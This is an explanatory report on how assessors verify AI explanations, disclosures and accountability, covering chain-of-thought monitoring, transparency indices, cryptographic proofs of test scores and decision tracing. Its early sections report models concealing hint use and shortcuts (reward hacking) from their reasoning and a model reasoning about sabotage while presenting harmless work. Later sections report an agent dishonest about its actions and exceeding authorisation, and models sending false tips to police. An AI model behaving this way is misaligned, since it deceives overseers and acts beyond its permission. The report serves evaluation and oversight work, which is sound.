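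These higher rates don't establish that models' explanations have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit, the grader used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the supplier may have updated the model in the meantime. The choice of grader alone can change the rate substantially. One grader put the average for all 12 models at 69.7%, while another put it at 82.6% from the same text. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. A faithfulness rate is close to meaningless without knowing which grader and hints were used, and comparisons are safest between models in the same experiment.

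Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers.

Agents may be harder to monitor in this way, because much of what influences them arrives through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning stated the decision to tailor it. Every model stated this less often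 when the information came from a tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference from the raw emails and notes.

What matters for oversight is how often the model tailors its answer without saying so in its reasoning:

silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, the silent share is 20% of all answers. A model that rarely follows preferences can have a small silent share even if its reasoning seldom states the decision, so an assessor should report both rates. Gema and colleagues also told the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning, but this did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages.

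A mention of the hint doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer. To test that, researchers can interfere with the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the model needs it. It also adds its own experiments, which insert an error to see whether the rest of the text follows from what came before. If the model reaches the same answer after a crucial step has been corrupted, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The paper's results indicate that the role of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. *Position* (2026) describes another check, in which researchers change the factor that was decisive according to the reasoning and compare the model's new behaviour with what the reasoning implied.

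Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore much stronger evidence than reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, because models so often leave out what influenced them. In the UK AISI test described under safety, for example, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, and the finished work concealed this.

### Gemini and the penalty on reasoning

Training can make that silence more common. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Over that training run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and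 safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of them in its reasoning declined. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, there were 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

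Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, although one small pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models. An assessor who plans to rely on written reasoning should ask the developer whether anything in training rewarded or punished its content, since the assessor can't tell from the text alone. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

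### An attribute or a means to safety

People disagree about whether interpretability is something to verify for its own sake or a way of verifying safety. NIST lists it alongside safety as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The case for verifying it for its own sake is clearest where someone has to act on a decision or live with it, because they would need an explanation even if the assistant were perfectly safe. A patient who waited four hours can reasonably ask why, and an error rate below 1 in 200 doesn't explain the wait. The nurse also needs a reason for the case at hand to judge whether to overrule the assistant.

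Interpretability can be valued as a means to other goals. NIST itself observes that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. An assessor looking for a hidden flaw doesn't need an explanation as such, and should use whatever method finds the flaw most reliably. In AuditBench, tools that read internal activity did worse at this than clever questioning. Karvonen and colleagues argue that interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method can check the answer. If so, their value in an assessment depends on what they add to the other evidence, and a high interpretability score has no value in itself if the system is dangerous.

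The dispute matters in practice when interpretability reduces accuracy, a trade-off that NIST acknowledges. Suppose the hospital can choose between a model that makes serious errors with 1 in 400 urgent adults and gives no usable reasons, and a model that makes them with 1 in 250 but gives faithful reasons. If interpretability is only a means, the hospital should choose the first model unless the reasons help nurses catch enough errors to make up the difference, which the trial with two groups of nurses could measure. If patients are owed a reason, the hospital might accept somewhat more errors to provide one. Measurement can show how much accuracy would be lost, but NIST says that resolving such trade-offs depends on the values at stake.

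Both positions can be right about different claims. The assessor should test an explanation, such as "This patient was in level 2 because of low oxygen", directly by changing the oxygen reading. For a safety claim, such as "This model has no hidden tendency to cheat", the assessor should ask how often the interpretability tool has found real flaws that other methods missed.

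## Transparency: checking that disclosures are complete and true

An explanation covers a single ranking, but the medical director has to decide whether to use the assistant at all. That decision requires information such as how often the assistant makes serious errors and with which patients. A developer is transparent when it gets information to the people who need it, in a form they can use. An assessor has to check whether the developer disclosed everything it should have, and whether what it disclosed is true.

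Suppose the developer fills in every heading on the hospital's form and reports a serious error rate of 1 in 400, but doesn't mention that it measured this rate on the model's training records. A check for missing entries would find nothing, yet the director would be worse off than if the developer had left the entry blank, because a blank would have prompted a question.

The developer could also hand over 40,000 pages of accurate test logs. An engineer could work out the error rates by age group from them in a month, but the director couldn't. Completeness therefore depends on the reader's questions as well as the amount of material. An assessor can test this by giving the document to several hospital managers and asking them a question such as which age group has the highest error rate. If most of them can't find the answer within an hour, the disclosure is incomplete for those readers.

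An assessor can sample disclosures in two directions, as financial auditors do with records. To check truth, the assessor picks published statements and looks for the internal records behind them. To check completeness, the assessor starts from the internal records and looks for the matching disclosures. Only the second check would expose a developer that ran twelve tests and published the best three, because every published figure would pass the first. For example, the assessor might draw 60 changes at random from the developer's software log and look for each in the published list of changes. If all 60 are there, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than 5% of changes are missing from the list, provided the log is complete.

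### Lists of what to disclose

To find omissions in a disclosure, an assessor needs a list of what it should contain. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed one in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test data, results for different groups of people and known limits. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, provides questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning. From a datasheet, the hospital might learn that the training records came from three city hospitals and included hardly anyone over 90. But developers write these documents themselves and decide how much detail to give, so two cards with the same headings can differ greatly in usefulness.

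A disclosure index scores companies against the same list of indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Most of the companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for six that did not.

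The average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They often published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model did well because it can do the task or because it saw the test material in training.

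The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this fall, but the three figures are not directly comparable. Much of the 2024 rise came from letting companies submit information they had never published before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers then changed the indicators for 2025, made several harder to meet, and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which may also be partly due to the new indicators. There were also real reversals, such as AI21 Labs disclosing its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

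The index measures completeness much better than truth. One indicator covers whether a company discloses the amount of compute used in its final training run, and a false figure could satisfy it as easily as a true one. The total score is also hard to interpret because the indicators are weighted equally, so disclosing water use adds as much to it as disclosing the overlap between training data and tests. A buyer should therefore look up the few indicators that matter for the decision and ignore the total.

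### What the law requires

Three laws set minimum disclosures for developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to be closer to California's law, has not yet taken effect.

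| Law | What developers must publish | What they give only to authorities or customers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and reports of serious incidents with systemic-risk models | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for those already on the market |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | January 2026 |
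| New York RAISE Act | Documents similar to California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

None of the three would get the hospital error rates by age group, because they concern general-purpose models and mostly very severe harms. The hospital has to demand them in its contract.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to tell the truth, but someone still has to detect false statements, and outsiders can seldom see the weights, data or test records needed to check them.

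### Proving a test score without showing the model

In 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers should make claims that outsiders can verify. They proposed ten ways to support such claims, including outside audits, bounties for finding flaws, records of the development process and secure hardware. Proving a claim about a large language model cryptographically was far out of reach at the time, but researchers have since done it.

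*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could prove a test score while keeping the model's weights secret. The auditor first decides what to measure and what result counts as a pass. The developer then publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights but that the developer can't later match to different ones. The auditor reveals the test questions only after this, because a developer who saw them before fixing the weights could train the model to pass that particular test. The developer runs the model on the questions and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor checks against the commitment, the questions and the score.

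A check that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described in 1977 shows how an auditor can confirm a long calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that W × X = Y, where:

- W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to combine the rows of Y: 1 × (19, 22) + 10 × (43, 50) = (449, 522). Combining the rows of W in the same way gives (31, 42), and multiplying that by X also gives (449, 522), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the first result would have been (449, 532) and the claim would have failed. For tables with thousands of rows, this takes thousands of times less work than the full multiplication.

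The developer must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew they would be 1 and 10, it could add 10 to the 19 and subtract 1 from the 43, and the two errors would cancel. When the auditor draws the numbers from billions of possibilities after the developer has committed to its answer, a wrong product almost never passes the check.

In this simple form, the auditor has to see W. A zero-knowledge proof adds cryptography that lets the developer answer such random questions about the committed weights without revealing them. Liang and colleagues' system chains these checks from the model's last layer back to its first, and uses public lookup tables for steps other than addition and multiplication.

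Another way to make a test score checkable is to run the test on protected hardware. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The sealed area loads the model and the test, computes a fingerprint of each, runs the test, and signs the fingerprints and the score with a key that originates with the chip's maker. Outsiders then check the signature. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a trial of this method with three safety benchmarks and a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The sealed area was on ordinary processors, so the test cost 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor (GPU) and ran 100 times more slowly.

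AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 now have sealed areas of their own, which should reduce the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such chips might certify the result of a specific safety evaluation, among other things, but that the method still needs research before governments could rely on it. Outsiders also have to trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a flaw in the maker's keys or software, or a leak of information from the chip while it runs, would undermine the guarantee.

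### Costs and the largest model so far

Zero-knowledge proofs now require much less computation. According to *DiFR* (2025), an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to compute commitments. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that handles Llama 4 Maverick. With 400 billion parameters, Maverick is the largest model in the table below, although it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

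FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on one H100 to prove a single token after a 1,024-token text, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method. It is faster when it proves many requests together. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second and says checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Computing the fingerprint takes 39 minutes and is done once per model.

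Other systems make different trade-offs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, including the random choices between possible next words, but does not hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) saves work by dividing a model's computation into parts and proving only some of them.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Hides the weights? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
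| FlashProve, from Anthropic | 400 billion parameters | By default, one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | Yes | About 72 times ordinary use per GPU, or 94 times under the heaviest load |
| Sable, from Solberg | 32 billion | A whole reply, with up to 16,384 tokens in total | No | 41 to 50 times ordinary use, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Sampled proofs, from Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of the computation's 163 parts | No | 21 minutes per proof |
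| zkLLMPoT, from Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | A score on the auditor's questions | Yes, by design | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, added up from timings of separate steps |

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one token. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve could prove a model's answers to 1,000 such questions of up to 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours on one H100. That is practical for a safety test that a developer runs once per release.

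Tests of agents are harder to prove. The attacks in UK AISI's test developed over long tasks, which would not fit into 1,024 tokens. Solberg's system can handle 16 times as much text, but it is unsuitable for secret models because about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Partial proofs take less work per unit of computation, but they can easily miss an error. In Lim and Yong's test on a model with 70 billion parameters, the system always proved the first and last parts and chose three of the other 161 at random, so it had a 1.9% chance of catching a single false part among those 161. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits.

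Claims about training are even harder to prove. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with about 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and large language models have thousands of times more parameters. Cryptography is therefore least useful for checking claims about training data, one of the subjects companies disclose least about, and someone has to inspect the developer's records instead.

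### What a proven score leaves open

A proven score is only as informative as the test. If the auditor's 1,000 questions measure whether a model can name safety rules, the proof doesn't show whether the model follows them. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is evidence about one specific property and not a broader guarantee of safety.

The tested model may also differ from the one that customers use. Lim and Yong note that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name", so a provider could prove a score for one model and sell another under the same name. The provider can partly address this by proving that its everyday replies come from the model with the same fingerprint. Proving every reply would take too much computing, but customers could pick some at random after the provider has answered. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, a sample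 of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. With FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to the provider's computing. The provider might refuse to prove a reply that would reveal the substitution, so customers should count a refusal as a failure.

Even if the provider is honest, the model covered by the proof normally differs from the one it serves. The four systems in the table prove results for a version that uses whole numbers, while providers normally serve models with floating-point numbers, which computers round in slightly different ways. Solberg compared the two versions of one model and found that they preferred the same next token in 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the two versions' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by at most 1.6 points. A proven average is therefore good evidence about the served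 model, but a proof that the whole-number version never failed is weaker evidence, since a rare failure may depend on small differences.

Song proposes to prove the floating-point model's own computation by checking random pieces of it and allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Stricter settings make the proof take more computation, and the full proof Song reports already took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

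Finally, the fingerprint usually covers only the weights, so a change to the rest of the hospital's system, such as the thresholds between levels, could harm patients without affecting the proof.

### How much developers should publish

Proofs let outsiders check a few claims about a secret model, such as its test scores, but not most of what they want to know. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) argue that publishing more can't by itself justify trust in the most capable systems and their developers. Some information is rightly confidential, such as the details of how a company protects its weights from theft, and some means little without expert interpretation. Public documents also rarely show the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine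 confidential material and publish their conclusions, with a grade for how much assurance each audit provides.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues for publishing more, because private disclosure can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. It observes that under voluntary commitments and recent laws, information increasingly goes privately to selected recipients, as with the incident reports in the legal table. If only a regulator knows about a problem, the people affected can't contest it. Outside researchers also need to see how a test was done before they can correct it.

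Brundage and colleagues are right that publication can't replace an inspection, because readers of even the most detailed report can't find what the developer left out. But their argument justifies secrecy only for details that would help a thief or an attacker, or expose real trade secrets, and companies withhold much more than that. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose than a frontier developer. A company that published its training compute a year earlier also can't easily argue that it must now keep the figure secret.

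California's law offers a workable compromise. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An assessor with access to that version can check whether the redacted passages match the description. The public still has to trust the assessor, so the assessor should publish the criteria and methods even when the evidence has to stay secret.

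## Accountability: checking that someone can be held to answer

Suppose a patient with a heart attack waits four hours because the assistant put them in level 4. If the developer is transparent, the family can look up the version number and the error rate. But there may still be nobody who has to explain this particular error to them or who has the power to do anything about it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an organisation. At the hospital, the actor might be the medical director, and the forum might be a health regulator, a court or a complaints board.

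Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think the actor only has to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens argues that without possible consequences the actor is only providing information, but he doesn't require that anyone actually impose them. Consequences can also be informal, and an ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still get a patient compensated. An assessor therefore needs to find out who could act on a bad answer and what powers they have, but doesn't need to find that the hospital has punished anyone.

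This definition rules out some arrangements that look accountable. A hospital's software might record every reading, ranking and click while nobody is in charge of the assistant. An investigator could find out what happened to the patient, but nobody would have to justify it. Another hospital might make a manager responsible for the assistant but give that manager no access to the records. The family would have someone to question, and the hospital could dismiss the manager, but the manager couldn't explain the error.

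Every part of this relation lies outside the model, so testing the model alone cannot verify it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) notes that algorithms are not moral or legal agents, so only the organisations that design and use them can answer for them. Model tests can still give the forum evidence, for instance that the developer knew about a weakness before the sale.

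### Tracing decisions

To check whether the hospital could explain a decision, an assessor picks one and tries to reconstruct it. The table shows what the assessor would look for if the assistant put a patient in level 4 at 14:32 on 3 March.

| Part of the trace | Where the assessor looks | How the trace might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The log of software updates | The developer updated the assistant twice that day, and the log gives only the date. |
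| Data | The readings and notes as they stood at 14:32 | The record system has overwritten the first blood pressure with a later one. |
| Approver | The login of the nurse who confirmed the level | Six nurses share one login. |
| Reason | The reason on the screen, and the nurse's note | The nurse could only choose "clinical judgement" from a menu. |

The assessor can then run the stored version on the stored data. If it doesn't produce level 4 again, something is missing from the record or the assistant's output varies between runs.

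Suppose the assessor draws 59 of the past year's rankings at random and can trace them all. If 5% of all rankings were untraceable, a random sample of 59 would have only a 4.8% chance of including none of them (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rankings are untraceable. If one ranking in the sample can't be traced, the assessor needs a total sample of 93, with no other failures, to reach the same conclusion.

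The hospital made a much stronger claim, that it could name the person with authority over every ranking. In a department with 100,000 arrivals a year, 5% would be 5,000 patients. Software can search all the records for missing names, but it can't check whether the names are right. The assessor should also draw the sample from the reception desk's list of arrivals, because a ranking that left no record can't appear in a sample of records. A random sample will contain few serious errors, so the assessor should trace all the known ones separately.

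A perfect result shows that the records exist, but not that anyone acts on them. A nurse may have confirmed every ranking with one click, without reading it. If a nurse confirmed 4,000 rankings and overruled none, and senior doctors later judged 40 of them badly wrong, the records would be complete but would suggest that the nurse had stopped supervising the assistant.

### Agents that act through other agents

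Tracing responsibility is harder when an AI agent works through other agents. For example, a hospital clerk asks an agent to arrange a follow-up visit. That agent asks a second agent to organise transport. The second agent asks a taxi company's agent for a car, and the taxi company's agent cancels another patient's ride to free one. To find out who should answer for the cancelled ride, an assessor needs a record of each handover showing who gave the instruction, on whose authority, what it was, and what it allowed the next agent to do.

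One missing record can prevent the assessor from tracing the whole chain. If each handover has a complete record 98% of the time, and gaps occur independently, the assessor can trace about 94% of chains with three handovers (0.98³) but only 82% of chains with ten. The agents may also belong to different companies, so the hospital needs contracts that let it see the other companies' records. The simplest arrangement for the patient is for the hospital to answer for the whole chain and settle with the other companies afterwards.

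The records should come from the software that passes the messages and runs the tools, because an agent's own account may be wrong. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI found in testing that its model GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

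When an agent causes trouble outside the company that built it, the forum may lack power over that company. Stan (2026) reports in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* that an Australian Senate inquiry asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, to appear after an OpenAI agent accessed the country's Medicare statistics portal. The inquiry knew whom to question, but asking them to appear is weaker than having the power to make them answer.

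### Who can stop a release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about its actions and at staying within what the user had authorised. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

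The decision is stronger evidence than a written policy would be, because OpenAI gave up something valuable. The launch was only days or weeks away, and the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But this is a single case, which Zeff calls rare for a major developer, and it shows only that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI. To find out how reliably bad results stop releases, an assessor would need a list of all the models that fell short of a standard, including any that the company released anyway.

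A company can make a cautious decision without being accountable for it, if its leaders could have decided either way without ever having to justify their choice. An assessor would therefore ask who decided, whether anyone more senior could have reversed the decision, and who could have demanded an explanation if OpenAI had released the model.

In a governance review, the assessor finds out who may approve a release, stop one, or switch a system off. The assessor starts with the documents that assign these powers, then checks whether the people named have ever used them and what happened when they did. The assessor should also check that the company set its standard for release before it saw the test results. Otherwise, the people who want to release a model could lower the standard until the model passes.

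Interviews show whether staff know and believe what the documents say. The assessor could ask several night nurses, separately, who can switch off the assistant at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If they give three different names, the hospital's written procedure is not working. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing a range of people close to a product's development, partly to learn what its measurements leave out. For example, someone chose how many false alarms the assistant may raise to avoid missing one urgent patient. That choice depends on values, and the test results don't show who made it or why.

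### Complaints and past incidents

The hospital also claimed that every patient who complains receives an answer within 30 days from an officer with power to put things right. An assessor can follow a sample of real complaints from the first letter to the outcome. The dates are easy to check. To find out whether the officer has any real power, the assessor looks for complaints that changed something, for example by correcting a patient's record or getting the developer to alter a threshold. If 80 complaints in a row ended with the same letter, reading some of the files should show whether all 80 were unfounded or the officer can't do much.

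A small number of complaints can be a bad sign. Senior doctors who review past cases will find some patients whom the assistant ranked too low. The assessor can ask those patients whether they knew that software had ranked them, and whether they knew how to complain. If most of them didn't know, the lack of complaints is weak evidence of how well the hospital treats its patients.

For past incidents, the assessor checks whether the organisation changed anything and whether the change worked. Suppose the hospital investigated the heart attack case and decided that patients with chest pain must stay in level 1 or 2 until a nurse has seen them. The assessor enters a test patient with chest pain, then searches for similar errors made since the change. The search is needed because a fix can fail, as Waymo's corrective steps in May 2026 did. The hospital's list of incidents may also be incomplete,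 so the assessor should compare it with complaints and legal claims.

AI developers have begun to report more of their own incidents. According to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the police and filed visa forms during tests, and the White House now requires disclosure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes investigating misalignment incidents in its guidelines for training new models. A forum can ask about these reports and investigations, but an assessor still has to check what the company changed afterwards.

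### Internal audits

A company can run many of these checks on itself before it releases a product. Raji and colleagues set out a widely cited procedure for this in 2020, drawing on aviation, finance and medical devices. Each of its five stages produces documents that a later investigator can use.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | An ethical review and an assessment of social impact |
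| Mapping | Find out who works on the system, interview them and begin listing possible failures | A list of the people involved and their roles, and interview records |
| Collecting documents | Check that the product team has recorded what it should have | A checklist, with model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, and a chart of how likely and how severe each failure is |
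| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs | A repair plan, a design history file and a final report |

The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep evidence that they followed the required design steps. For an AI system, it collects the documents from all five stages so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. If the heart attack patient's family sued, for example, the file might show whether anyone had warned the developer that its training records contained missed heart attacks.

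Raji and colleagues apply the procedure to an imaginary tool that screens for child abuse. False alarms could separate families, and missed cases could leave a child injured or dead. The audit might lead the company to delay or cancel the project, but the procedure gives the auditors no power to insist on this. They present their findings to the company's leaders, who decide.

The main advantage of internal auditors is that they can examine training data and intermediate models that outsiders rarely see. Their main weakness is that they share the company's interests. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can turn into a way of managing the company's reputation. In Bovens's terms, a company that audits itself is both the actor that must explain its conduct and the forum that judges it.

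A more recent approach is to bring outsiders into the company. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. The pilot could give outsiders some of the access that internal auditors have. But evaluating a model's alignment doesn't show who answers for releasing it, so the pilot will reveal little about accountability unless the assessors also examine how OpenAI makes its decisions.

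### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces were choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also ran Anthropic's Claude.

The Pentagon has not published an account of what went wrong. O'Connor writes that US officials confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, which attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review found three contributing factors: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance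 on Palantir's system.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike. He added that this use didn't violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he, too, believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The same article cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

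These statements are compatible, since a person can approve a target that software recommended from old intelligence. But "a human decided" doesn't identify the person or establish that they had the time and information to refuse. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. If so, the person who approved the strike may have been in much the same position as the manager who can't see the records. Amodei was in that position too, if Anthropic had no way to find out what its model had done.

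Several forums have asked for answers. The military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, American lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A UN mission has cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings.

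Although the findings are secret, the military may well be able to trace the whole decision, including which intelligence listed the site, what Maven recommended, who approved the strike and who ignored the warnings. But even complete records don't make anyone accountable to the public or to the families of the dead until the Pentagon explains the decision to people who can question and judge it.

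## Valid measures, access and independence of the assessor

The military is investigating its own conduct in the Minab strike, so outsiders have little basis for judging its conclusions. An assessment of any attribute of an AI system can have the same weakness. Before relying on a result, the hospital's medical director needs to know whether the test measured the right thing, whether the assessor could see enough to check the claim, and whether anyone with a stake in the result controlled the work.

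### When a safety score measures something else

Suppose the developer advertises a "safety score" for the language model that reads the nurses' notes. The score is the share of 500 written questions about emergency care that the model answers correctly, and it rose from 70% to 90% with the new version. But the new version is a larger model, and it also gained 20 points on law exams and school mathematics, so it is probably just better at answering questions. The score doesn't measure whether the model puts fewer heart attacks in level 5, which is what the director wants to know.

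Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to check construct validity, which an assessor could apply to the safety score. Do the 500 questions cover everything important, including children and patients who can't speak? Do they resemble real use, where a nurse types hurried fragments? Do versions with higher scores later make fewer serious errors on real patients? Does the score correlate with other tests of safety, but not with tests of unrelated abilities such as law?

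Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a check like the last one to safety tests in common use. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exams. They combined these into one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results on which the models differ most. That single number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

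ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, a value near 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

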